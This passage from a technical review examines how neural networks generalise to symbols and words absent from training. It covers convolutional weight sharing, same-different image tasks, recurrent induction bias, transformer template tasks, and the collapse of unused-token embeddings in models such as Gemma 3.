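In their second experiment, Mitchell and Bowers used the infants' sentences, such as *ga ti ga* and *ga ti ti*, and gave each of the 12 words a one-hot code. The test words *wo*, *fe*, *de* and *ko* did not appear in training. Unlike the infants, the network was trained on 32 labelled examples covering both patterns, and it then had to classify four new sentences as ABA or ABB.

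Sharing weights across positions does not help with new words, so the network treats each word as a position instead. The input is a grid with 12 rows, one for each word, and three channels, one for each time step. Each filter is one row high and has three weights, and the network applies the same three to every word. There are two filters, one for each answer, and max-pooling takes each filter's highest value across the grid.

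In *wo fe wo*, the row for *wo* contains 1, 0, 1, because the word comes first and third. The row for *fe* contains 0, 1, 0, and the other ten rows contain only zeros. Suppose training has produced the filter 101, which detects a word in first and third place, and the filter 011, which detects a word in second and third place.

| Sentence | Row | Its values | Filter 101 | Filter 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
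| *wo fe wo* | *wo* | 1 0 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | *fe* | 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Maximum | | **2** | **1** |
| *wo fe fe* | *wo* | 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | *fe* | 0 1 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Maximum | | **1** | **2** |

The higher maximum gives the right answer both times. Softmax turns scores of 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the filters' weights were five times as large, the scores would be 10 and 5, and the first probability would be above 0.99.

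The calculation does not depend on which word is in which row, so filters trained on *ga* and *ti* work equally well for *wo* and *fe*. Averaged over 100 runs, the network classified all the new sentences correctly. A control network with the same number of hidden units and the same pooling, but separate weights for each word, scored 45%, about chance level.

Sliding a filter over time instead would not have helped. The three time steps would be the positions and the 12 words would be the channels, so a filter covering one step would have 12 weights, one for each word. What it learned about *ga* at the first step would apply to *ga* at the third, but the weights for *wo* and *fe* would keep their random starting values. A filter covering all three steps would fit in only one position, so it would not reuse any weights.

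This is also why Marcus's simple recurrent network could not complete "a blicket is a", although it used the same weights at every time step.

### What the designer has to know

The two tasks needed different kinds of weight sharing, although they look alike. The relevant symmetry is moving a digit to another position for the digits, and replacing one word with another wherever it occurs for the sentences. Someone has to identify the symmetry in advance and arrange the input to suit it.

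Copying also requires the input and output positions to correspond. Mitchell and Bowers point out that people depend on this too. If each position had its own arbitrary symbols in place of 0 and 1, and the output order were scrambled, the correct output for !h*7@ might be 8j?:y. People would also have to guess how to handle a symbol they hadn't seen before.

The sentence network needs a separate row for every word. The designers had reserved a row for *wo*, which was absent from the training sentences, but a thirteenth word would have no row. A code made of speech features would avoid this limit, but the method would fail because different words can share a feature. In *ba po po*, for instance, both consonants are made with the lips, so the row for that feature would contain 1, 1, 1. Both filters would output 2 for that row, and the network could not distinguish the two patterns.

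The comparison also happens in the row. A plain network receives *wo* in first place and *wo* in third place through two unrelated inputs. Here both arrive in the same row, so a sum of 2 can occur only when one word fills both places. The design in effect builds in the fact that the two inputs stand for the same word, but the network still has to learn from the examples which places to check.

Because every word goes through the same filters and max-pooling discards the row position, the network cannot learn anything about a particular word. For example, it cannot learn the rule "ABA and starting with *ga*", and neither can a strict relational bottleneck.

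### Is a shared filter a variable?

These results refute the assumption, which McClelland and Plaut, like Marcus, held, that generalisation requires feature overlap. In the sentence task, the training and test items share no active input units.

Mitchell and Bowers say that Marcus correctly identified training independence as a limiting factor. Their networks succeed because they remove it, so they do not refute his explanation of the original failures.

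Whether the filter is effectively a variable is harder to settle. A rule such as "the first item X is the same as the third item Y" applies to any word because it mentions no particular word. The convolutional network instead has a copy of the same detector for every word. Mitchell and Bowers regard these as two ways to meet the same requirement, that replacing the words should make no difference. Marcus would probably say that this concedes his point, since he had called a device that copies one digit at a time "patently symbolic". In 2018 he also included translation invariance, which convolution and pooling aim for, in a list of ten abilities that he thought human-like minds must have from the start.

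A program that has stored *wo* in a variable, however, can print it, compare it with something else or pass it on to another rule. The sentence network can't do these things, because after max-pooling it retains only that some word came both first and third. Like a variable, it works the same way whichever word appears, which is all the task needs, but it has few of a variable's other uses. This seems to describe the network better than either "rule" or "no rule".

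Mitchell and Bowers suggest that symmetry may be a useful way to think about human generalisation. They do not present convolution as a model of how infants or adults do the task, and they think its details are probably not realistic for a brain.

### Same or different in a picture

Convolutional networks were made for images, but they have been poor at detecting when a picture contains the same shape twice, and this is one of their best-documented weaknesses.

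Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine networks with up to six convolutional layers on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, 23 problems made of simple outline shapes. Each problem had a million training images. The networks did well on many problems about position, such as whether one shape lies between two others, but worse on those about sameness. On the hardest, which asks whether one shape is the mirror image of another, the best network was not clearly above chance, whereas people had learned the same rule from about six examples.

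The 23 problems differ in many ways, so Kim and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. Each image contained two small square patterns of random black and white pixels. One network had to classify the patterns as the same or different, and another had to classify them as side by side or one above the other. Both tasks used the same 20 million images. Every network learned the position task almost at once. On the sameness task, more than half of the ten runs never rose above chance when the images were larger than 60 by 60 pixels. Networks with more layers or more filters failed to learn more often, though they were more accurate when they did learn.

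Larger patterns made no difference, even though a pattern of 3 by 3 pixels has 512 possible forms and one of 7 by 7 has more than 500 trillion, so the networks were not memorising patterns. Kim and colleagues suspect that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative region that cancel out if the same pattern lies under both. Each template works for any pattern, but only for one distance and direction between the two regions. For patterns of 4 by 4 pixels, there are about 1,400 combinations of distance and direction in an image 30 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide.

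This explains why sharing weights over space is not enough for judging whether two shapes are the same. Convolution generalises what it has learned to shifts of the whole picture, which move both shapes together. But the judgement must also hold when only one shape moves, and convolution doesn't help with that.

When Kim and colleagues put each pattern in a separate image and ran both images through the same convolutional layers, the difficulty almost disappeared. Networks learned the task at every image size within five million examples. This design, called a Siamese network, shares weights between objects as well as between positions, but it relies on the researcher to separate the objects first.

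### Deeper networks and unfamiliar shapes

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) solved the outline problems with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. The earlier results were therefore not proof that such networks cannot learn sameness, though the paper points out that later authors often cited them as such. According to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, networks of this type scored above 95% on four of the sameness problems, including the mirror-image one, after first learning to classify ordinary photographs and then training on 400,000 images.

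The same review describes a shortcut that needed only 20 training images. It converts each picture into its frequency spectrum, where repeated patterns appear as peaks. This gives the classifier a ready-made measure of similarity, much as an identity marker does for a network.

In all these tests, the new images came from the same generator as the training images. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) tested networks on shapes that looked different from those in training. Bowers also co-authored the digit and sentence experiments. They made nine new versions of one problem, including ones with filled shapes, coloured outlines and arrows, and a "lines" version whose differing pairs are mirror images. They measured performance by the probability that a network gives a random "same" image a higher score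 than a random "different" one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

ResNets trained on the original outlines scored above 0.9 on new outlines. They also did well on polygons, which look similar, but scored 0.7 or less on coloured outlines, filled shapes, lines and arrows. Training on nine of the ten versions and testing on the tenth helped considerably, but scores on the lines version stayed at 0.7 or below. Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all ten versions and tested them on four new kinds of shape. The networks did reasonably well on rectangles but poorly on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, mostly because they classified different shapes as the same. The connected squares were the shapes from the lines version, which the networks had learned, with one horizontal line added.

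Giving the network a separate image of each object did not fully solve this problem either. A Siamese network trained on irregular polygons still did poorly on the lines version. Training on all ten versions raised its performance on connected squares from poor to above 0.8, but it was still not perfect on the new shapes. This does not conflict with the finding of Kim and colleagues, who measured only how quickly a Siamese network learns from a constant supply of new images. Separating the objects makes sameness easier to learn from given data, but what the network learns can still depend on how the training shapes look.

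Puebla and Bowers concluded that the convolutional networks of the time could not learn the relation and that some kind of symbolic machinery might be necessary. Two later studies improved on their results without adding symbolic machinery.

### Better starting weights

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) varied the networks' prior training. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches and relates them by attention. Some networks started with random weights, some had been trained to classify photographs, and some had been trained with CLIP to match 400 million images to their captions. They then trained each network on 6,400 images of one type, made from 1,200 objects, and tested it on new objects.

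Both designs performed at chance on outline shapes when they started from random weights. This suggests that having 50 layers did not fully explain the earlier successes with ResNets, which had first been trained on photographs. With CLIP, accuracy on new objects of the same type was at least 97%. The table also gives average accuracy on the three other types of object.

| Type of object in training | ResNet, same type | ResNet, other types | Transformer, same type | Transformer, other types |
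|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline shapes | 97.7% | 83.9% | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 97.4% | 88.9% | 99.4% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 98.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of objects | 97.3% | 67.6% | 100% | 72.6% |

The best result came from a transformer, so it does not refute what Puebla and Bowers said about convolutional networks. Performance also depends heavily on the training images. The transformer trained on photographs scored 50% on outlines. A network trained on coloured objects can compare colour and texture and ignore shape. One CLIP transformer, trained on coloured shapes, answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. When it was trained on plain grey shapes instead, it did so for 2%.

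The figures are medians of five runs, and one of the five transformers trained on outlines did much worse than the others on new types. Even so, transformers trained on flat shapes were 80–90% accurate on realistic scenes of solid objects on a table, where the two objects could face different ways and so did not match pixel by pixel.

Attention may suit the task because it shares its weights more widely than convolution does. In *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms*, Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2025) describe a convolutional layer as equivariant under shifts of the whole input, and basic self-attention as equivariant under any reordering of its elements. Moving one patch while the others stay in place is such a reordering, so the same weights can compare two patches at any distance. The network then doesn't need a separate template for each arrangement, at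 least if codes for position do not interfere. But the transformer with random starting weights had this advantage too, and it still failed. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that CLIP helps because its images are varied, because there are many of them, or because its captions contain words like "same" and "two of", but they did not test these explanations separately.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks of Kim and colleagues and changed the training procedure instead. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that make the total error over all tasks as low as possible:

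total error = sum over tasks *t* of L_t(φ).

Their method, a form of meta-learning called MAML, looks for starting weights θ from which a single learning step on a task gives a low error on that task:

total error = sum over tasks *t* of L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)).

Here ∇L_t(θ) is the direction in which the error on task *t* rises fastest, and α is the step size. Each type of shape, such as polygons or arrows, counts as a task. In every training episode, the network took one step on 4 to 10 labelled images of one type and then had to classify three other images. A step that only memorised the labelled images would not help with the other three, so the method favours starting weights from which the network learns something more general.

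With ordinary training on ten types of shape, the networks were mostly at chance even on new images of those types. With MAML, the six-layer network was almost perfect on them. Gupta and colleagues gave both methods the same images. They then left one type at a time out of training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven types, and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest for lines, but still above chance.

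This is strong evidence that such networks can represent a fairly general kind of sameness and that ordinary training doesn't teach them to. It is weaker as an answer to Puebla and Bowers. The test on a new type seems to have worked like the training episodes. If so, the network first learned from 4 to 10 labelled examples of that type, whereas the ResNets received none. The ordinary networks also had little training data, since the episodes add up to roughly 100,000 images, a tenth of what Kim and colleagues used for a single problem.

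### Using one step many times

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so once it has learned one step correctly, it can repeat that step as often as necessary. This should help with sequences of new lengths, but it does not help with new words.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer applies the same weights at every position, but different layers have different weights, and the number of layers is fixed. A transformer can also look back at the whole input at every position and work out the answer afresh, whereas a recurrent network has only its current memory, which it has to update as each item arrives. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) call this need for step-by-step updates the "induction bias", by analogy with the induction step in a mathematical proof.

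They measured its effect using sums that keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. When that number is 5, the inputs 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 give the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. Some models learned only from the final answer. Others learned to write out all the running totals after reading the whole input, as a language model does when it reasons step by step. A third group learned to give each running total as soon as they read the matching number.

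For each condition, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 training runs succeed. This took more than 200,000 runs. The table shows the results for the simplest case, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, with a mixture of lengths up to 20. The Dense-SSM is a recurrent model in which each input multiplies the memory by a matrix.

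| What the model learns from | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Totals after the whole input | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| Total beside each input | about 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

Two examples can be enough because the task has only four cases to learn: the next digit is 0 or 1, and the count so far is even or odd. Two long strings can show each case several times, and a recurrent network that uses the same weights at every step can learn from each occurrence.

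The middle row reverses the order. To write the totals after the input has ended, a recurrent model has to store the whole string in its fixed-size memory, the same weakness that Jelassi and colleagues found in copying. Sharing weights over steps is therefore valuable when the model writes its answers as it reads the input, but can be a handicap when it writes them afterwards.

To find out whether a model reuses what it learns at one length for other lengths, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a *sharing factor*:

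sharing factor = examples needed to learn each length separately, added up ÷ examples needed to learn all lengths together.

If nine lengths need 100 examples each when learned separately but 300 in total when one model learns them together, the factor is 3. A factor of 1 means that nothing carries over between lengths. A factor below 1 means that the lengths interfere with one another, so training a separate model for each would take less data.

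On sums modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformers' factor was near or below 1 in all three formats. It was lowest, at 0.28, when they wrote out the totals after the input, which means that learning all the lengths together took about three and a half times as much data as learning them one by one. Even so, the transformers needed the fewest examples overall in this format. The LSTM and the Dense-SSM had factors around 1 in this format and well above 1 in the other two. In those other two, Mamba's factor was slightly higher than the transformer's but far lower than those of the LSTM and the Dense-SSM. The pattern was the same when the models combined rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the steps matters.

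Sharing was also associated with success on longer inputs. On sequences twice as long as any in training, transformers were at chance in every format. The Dense-SSM was almost always perfect when its training data gave a total beside each input, and so was the LSTM except in some of the harder conditions. These were small models trained from scratch on a single artificial task, and Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open how far the pattern holds for realistic tasks such as following the execution of a program. Transformers also apply the same weights at every position, so a lack of shared weights as such does not explain their failure. But nothing in their design makes them solve a long sum by repeating the step that solves a short one.

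All the numbers in the test sequences were familiar from training, so these results concern new lengths and not new symbols.

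## Transformers and symbols never seen in training, 2023–2026

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and most of those weights are also the same for every word. The exceptions are in the input embedding and output layers, where symbols never seen in training cause problems.

A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up that row when the token appears in the input. Each token also has a second row, its unembedding. The model takes the dot product of the last layer's output vector with every unembedding, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Looking up a row is the same as multiplying a one-hot code by a table of weights, so the embedding of Y consists of the weights from Y's input unit. Its unembedding consists of the weights into Y's output unit, and training independence therefore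 applies to both. Many models *tie* the two tables, so that each token has a single row for input and output.

Between the two ends are layers of attention heads, which work side by side. Each head has four matrices (tables of trainable numbers), called query, key, value and output. If x_i and x_j are the vectors at positions *i* and *j*, then

score of *j* for *i* = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K),

message from *j* = x_j W_V W_O.

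The head sums the messages, weighted by the softmax of the scores. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. All tokens share these matrices, so whether a head treats Y as it treats A depends on their embeddings.

### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied this with *template tasks*. A template is a string with placeholders, written as Greek letters. The toy language of doubled letters has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. Replacing each distinct placeholder with its own symbol gives examples such as AA and AB. The test uses symbols that never occurred in training. A template can also contain fixed text, as in "α=1; β=−1; print(α)", where only the variable names change.

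They proved that a sufficiently wide transformer generalises to unseen symbols on any such task if no string fits two templates and the training data are large and varied enough. They also proved, with a symmetry argument like Tupper and Shahriari's, that a fully connected network fails. On new strings from at least one of the two templates, its average squared error is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0.

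The contrast is easiest to understand in a very wide network in which training changes only the last layer. Its prediction for a new string depends only on a similarity score between that string and each training string. In a fully connected network with one-hot codes, this score depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. As in Li and colleagues' argument about overlap, that number is 0 when either YY or YZ is compared with any training string, so the network gives them the same prediction.

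The similarity score for a transformer also depends on which positions *within* a string match:

| | αα, first | αα, second | αβ, first | αβ, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second position | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the same for YY as for AA. It affects attention even when a head's weights are random. The two Ys in YY have the same embedding, so their scores differ only slightly, because of position, and the head divides its attention between them almost evenly. In YZ, the two symbols get unrelated scores, so the head usually divides its attention less evenly. Over many random heads, YY therefore produces the same pattern as AA, and YZ the same pattern as AB. The last layer only has to learn which pattern goes with which label.

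How well it learns this depends on two quantities:

error ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. For a single template, diversity is 1 divided by the share of its examples that contain its most frequent substituted symbol, and ρ is the lowest such value across the templates. If the examples draw equally on 1,000 symbols, each occurs in 2 of every 1,000 examples of αβ, so ρ is 500. Using four times as many symbols would halve the second term. But if one symbol occurs in half of a template's examples, ρ is at most 2, and adding examples with the same symbol frequencies will not reduce that term.

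The bound cannot be used to calculate how many examples are enough, because C is unknown. The proof also assumes a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer learns. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that training only the last layer of a real transformer also works, but that it takes more examples and more passes through the data than training the whole network.

### Two extra numbers in each head

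Ordinary transformers did learn template tasks in their experiments, but they needed a surprising amount of data for such simple rules. The theory suggested making the table of matches easier for a head to use. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this by adding *a*I to the product of the query and key matrices, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and *a* is a single trainable number. The score of position *j* for position *i* then increases by

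a × (x_i · x_j).

Random embeddings of length 1 have a dot product of 1 with themselves and close to 0 with one another. Suppose *a* is 3 and a head is at the last position of YZY, where the ordinary part of every score is 0. The scores become 3, 0 and 3, so the attention weights are 0.49 on each Y and 0.02 on Z. This works without any training on Y, because any vector matches itself. The term works like a comparison unit, but training determines how much it affects the head's attention.

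The second change helps the model output a symbol. Adding *b*I to the product of the value and output matrices adds *b* times x_j to the message from position *j*. A head that attends to Y therefore passes on Y's embedding. If the model's input and output embeddings are tied, this raises Y's output score. The effect resembles the pointer-style copying of earlier networks.

An ordinary transformer has trouble copying a symbol it never saw in training, even when that symbol is the whole input. With only one position to attend to, the score for writing token *j* after reading token *x* is w_j · M · w_x, where w_j and w_x are the tokens' embeddings and M combines the value and output matrices. The main change to M from training on "A gives A" raises the score for writing A after reading A by (w_A · w_A)², which is 1 for a vector of length 1. The same change raises the score for writing an unseen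 D after reading D by only (w_D · w_A)². For random embeddings, this is typically around 0.01 with 100 numbers and around 0.0001 with 10,000, so the network learns less about copying D from copying A as embeddings get larger.

With *b*I, training on A raises *b*, which raises the scores for A and D by the same amount. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved both results for the start of training, when the embeddings are still close to random. Their experiments were consistent with this, as ordinary transformers were worse at copying unseen symbols with larger embeddings, while the modified ones succeeded.

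On several template tasks, the changes reduced the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten. The number of available symbols equalled the number of examples, so the two quantities in the error bound rose together and their effects cannot be separated. The copying tests also kept the version of each network that did best on a separate set of unseen symbols, so any later loss of the ability would not appear in the results.

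The changes also helped slightly with ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on two collections of Wikipedia articles, with and without the 288 extra numbers. Adding them lowered perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on the smaller collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger. Some heads in the released GPT-2 had developed something like the *a*I term without the changes, which may be why it learned to tell ABA from ABB better than a GPT-2 with random starting weights.

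### An ability that fades

A transformer can also learn to handle new tokens and then lose the ability. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) showed this in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, by testing copies saved at different stages of training. They took sentences of the form "The *noun* is *adjective*" and replaced the embeddings of both words with random vectors, which made the sentences resemble "the gluck is wug". They then tested whether a small classifier, trained on BERT's internal activity for real words, could tell the noun from the adjective. Its accuracy rose early in BERT's training but had fallen to chance by the end.

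BERT had come to rely on what it had learned about particular words. In sentences with misplaced words, such as "The happy is dog", the classifier increasingly used a word's usual part of speech instead of its position.

The same thing happened in an artificial task that required the model to write the new tokens. After "gluck is wug", the correct answer to the query "gluck" is "wug gluck gluck", and the correct answer to "wug" is "wug wug wug". Small transformers trained on 10,000 tokens learned to do this with random embeddings and then lost the ability, although their accuracy on ordinary test items was nearly perfect. When a few tokens made up most of the training data, the models also failed on the rarest tokens they had seen in training.

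Anand and colleagues prevented the loss with *active forgetting*, a method that Chen and colleagues had developed for adding languages to a model. Every 1,000 steps, they replaced all the embeddings with new random ones and continued training. The rest of the network could not rely on any embedding for long, so it had to use the structure of the sentence. Accuracy on unseen tokens became almost perfect, no matter how unevenly tokens were distributed in the training data.

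The drawback is that the model cannot retain anything in its embeddings, including which words are usually nouns. In *temporary forgetting*, the resets stop after a certain number of steps. The models then learned the common tokens individually but still handled unseen ones from context. Anand and colleagues searched for the best timing separately for each token distribution.

### Why unused tokens become alike

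Lazić and colleagues identified another obstacle. During training, the unembeddings of tokens that never occur in the data move towards almost the same vector. If the embedding and unembedding tables are tied, the embeddings of these tokens do too, so the model can no longer tell these tokens apart when it reads them.

Whenever the correct next token is A, gradient learning pushes the unembeddings of all other tokens away from the current output vector. The strength of each push is proportional to the probability the model gave that token. Tokens used in training are sometimes correct, and each time, learning pulls their unembeddings toward the current output vector, which moves them in different directions. Y and Z are never correct, so their unembeddings receive almost the same pushes at every step. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training, makes all weights slightly smaller at each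 step, which shrinks any difference between the unembeddings of Y and Z.

Lazić and colleagues proved that each step multiplies the distance between the unembeddings of Y and Z by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p.

The learning rate is η and the strength of weight decay is λ, so the term −λη is the shrinkage that decay causes. The last term allows for slightly different pushes on Y and Z. In it, *r* is the maximum length of the output vector, which a standard component called layer normalization limits, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives to Y or Z on any training example. The distance must shrink whenever r²p is less than λ. As the model learns that Y and Z never occur, *p* approaches 0, so this condition eventually holds if the model fits its data well enough.

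With invented values of 0.01 for η, 0.1 for λ, 10 for *r* and 0.0005 for *p*, the factor is

1 − 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.9995.

One step makes little difference, but after 10,000 steps less than 1% of the original distance remains. If *p* were 0.002, the factor would be 1.001, and the formula would no longer guarantee that the distance shrinks.

The proof covers plain gradient descent, but most transformers are trained with another method, AdamW. Lazić and colleagues therefore trained transformers with AdamW and 100 unused tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between token vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The unused tokens were much more alike than the used ones, especially with layer normalization. Stronger weight decay made them more alike, but the effect appeared even without weight decay.

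The formula cannot explain that last case, since the factor is never below 1 when λ is 0, but the shared pushes might. For example, adding (−10, −10) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (−9, −10) and (−10, −9). The distance between the two vectors is unchanged, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.99.

In Marcus's copying task, the last output unit learned to stay off, while the weights from the last input unit did not change. A transformer with tied input and output embedding tables uses the same vector for a symbol in both roles, so training it never to output an unseen symbol Y also changes Y's input embedding. With separate tables, weight decay would shorten Y's input embedding without changing its direction.

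Lazić and colleagues think the collapse explains why resetting helps. It cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary models still failed when Anand and colleagues gave their test tokens fresh random embeddings, which had not collapsed. Resetting apparently also trains the rest of the network to handle unfamiliar vectors, besides keeping the vectors of unused tokens apart.

### Logic problems with new symbols

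Lazić and colleagues tested the remedies on small logic problems. For example, the model might be given the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, and have to decide whether B is true. It had to write out its reasoning, one new fact at a time, before answering yes or no. Each problem had 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules.

They trained ten-layer transformers on symbols drawn from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 tokens. In the tests, either the symbol in the question or all the symbols came from the 100 unused tokens. Some of the transformers had *copy attention*, a separate set of heads that, just before the output, add the original embeddings of the tokens they attend to. The *b*I term has a similar purpose, but in a deep network later layers can change the vector it passes on.

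| Embeddings | Ordinary transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails with one or more unseen symbols | Handles one unseen symbol after training on 9,600; fails when all are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Generalises | Generalises, with higher accuracy or from fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps | Generalises if there are enough training symbols | Generalises |
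| Reset every 100 steps, for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except after training on 150 symbols |

The ordinary transformer had learned never to write the unused tokens. In one problem, the rule was "If *enchanting* then U", where U was the unseen symbol, but the model wrote "If *enchanting* then *perfect*" in its reasoning. In other problems, it left U out of its list of facts. It therefore often failed to prove true statements, and most of its errors were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

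Copy attention solved this problem when only one symbol was new. The models trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all solved it early in training, but only the model trained on 9,600 kept the ability. When every symbol was new, copy attention failed regardless of training set size. A head can copy the embedding of the right symbol, but if the unused tokens have nearly identical embeddings, that symbol's output score will barely differ from the others.

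Freezing keeps the embeddings distinct, and copy attention makes it easier for the model to write a symbol it has never written. In the last row of the table, the unused tokens became alike again after the resets stopped, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the models with copy attention still worked. Lazić and colleagues think these models attended precisely enough to use the small differences that remained.

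The last row also conflicts with the success of temporary forgetting in the earlier study. Lazić and colleagues say that Anand and colleagues did not test copying, but the task with *gluck* and *wug* does require the model to write new tokens. The logic problems have up to 20 new symbols instead of two, and their answers are much longer. Either difference could explain the conflict, as could the timing of the resets. Lazić and colleagues could not explain why freezing or resetting only the embeddings of the logic symbols worked less well than doing so for all tokens.

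### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Gemma 3, a family of language models that Google released for others to adapt, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, including 99 that Google left unused so that developers can give them a meaning later. Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these unused tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens, using the versions of Gemma 3 trained to follow instructions.

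| Parameters | Average cosine similarity, unused tokens | Average cosine similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The larger models, which also have longer embeddings, show much less of the effect. At 0.24, two vectors are still far from identical.

Lazić and colleagues then trained the smallest model further on their logic problems, using 80 symbols. Accuracy reached about 90% in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps to reach that level with the unused tokens. The collapse is a plausible cause of the difference, but adjectives and letters have another advantage, since the model has already learned to read and write them. Giving the unused tokens new random embeddings before the extra training would help separate the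 two explanations.

### What fixed or random embeddings cost

Freezing the embeddings is a poor choice for a general language model. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers with 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers on ordinary web text, and freezing the embeddings raised the error considerably at every size. Copy attention lowered the error slightly. Predicting ordinary text depends on what particular words mean, and embeddings are a convenient place to store those meanings.

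In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had already taken this approach to its limit by giving every token a new random embedding for each training text and using the same vectors as unembeddings. A token kept its vector within a text, so the model could detect repeats, but it could not carry information about a particular token from one text to the next. The model treats "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as equivalent, because consistently renaming the letters turns one into the other. Since every symbol gets a new vector in every text, the model treats a symbol never seen in training like any other.

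The model has to work out what each symbol stands for, as if it were solving a cipher. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity recovered the real letters of an enciphered text with 99.6% accuracy by the end of a 512-character passage. At that point, the model's perplexity was 3.38 per character, compared with 2.00 for a model with ordinary embeddings. The gap was larger with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because most tokens occur only once or twice in a passage of that length.

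Random embeddings helped greatly on tasks that depend only on the symbols in the prompt. In the lookup task, the model reads a list such as "A→2, C→4, G→5" and must output the number that follows C. In the rearrangement task, it must reorder symbols as in earlier examples. The table gives the percentage of correct tokens for models with 150 million parameters.

| Training text and tokens | Lookup, ordinary | Lookup, random | Rearrangement, ordinary | Rearrangement, random |
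|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed text, characters | 48.5 | 91.8 | 27.7 | 59.4 |
| Mixed text, 32,000 tokens | 21.5 | 92.1 | 22.8 | 55.6 |
| Program code, 32,000 tokens | 4.3 | 80.2 | 8.6 | 67.4 |

Huang and colleagues regard full randomisation as far too strong for practical use. They also tried a compromise, giving each token a 20% chance of a random embedding in a given text. On varied language tasks, this improved a model's results somewhat more often than it harmed them.

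Anand and colleagues used a similar compromise to adapt GPT-2 large, which already had trained embeddings. They trained it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after every step. The model became much better at completing logical arguments about a subject with a random embedding, and remained about as good with real words. The same amount of ordinary training did not produce this improvement. Anand and colleagues present this as a first demonstration on one simple task.

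### Randomising only the variables

In formal languages, a designer often knows which symbols are arbitrary. Consistently renaming the variables in a formula doesn't change its meaning, but swapping "and" with "or" does. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Gol, 2024) therefore limits the randomisation to variables. Each variable's embedding has two parts. All variables share the first part, which the model learns and can use to recognise a token as a variable. The second is a random vector that distinguishes one variable from another and changes at every training step. Operators such as "and" keep ordinary learned embeddings.

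They tested the method on two kinds of logic problem, in which the model had to find values that make a formula true. Propositional formulas combine statements with operators such as "and" and "either… or". Temporal formulas also specify when a statement must hold, such as always or at some point. The training formulas had at most five variables. The test formulas had up to ten, and some were longer than any in training. The model solved 77.7% of the propositional problems and 90.8% of the temporal ones.

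An alternative is to give an ordinary transformer ten variable names and shuffle them during training, so that all ten embeddings are updated even though no formula has more than five variables. This did less well than the random embeddings on both kinds of problem. Only a transformer trained on formulas with ten variables did better than the random embeddings.

With random vectors, a different draw can change the answer. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, removed the randomness with a transformer that makes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable. In the stream for *a*, the formula "*a* and not *b*" becomes "THIS and not OTHER", and in the stream for *b* it becomes "OTHER and not THIS". The model needs only two learned embeddings for variables, and it uses the same weights in every stream. Some of its attention layers combine the streams so that it can relate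 one variable to another. The score for writing *a* comes from the stream for *a*, and the scores for operators are averages over all the streams.

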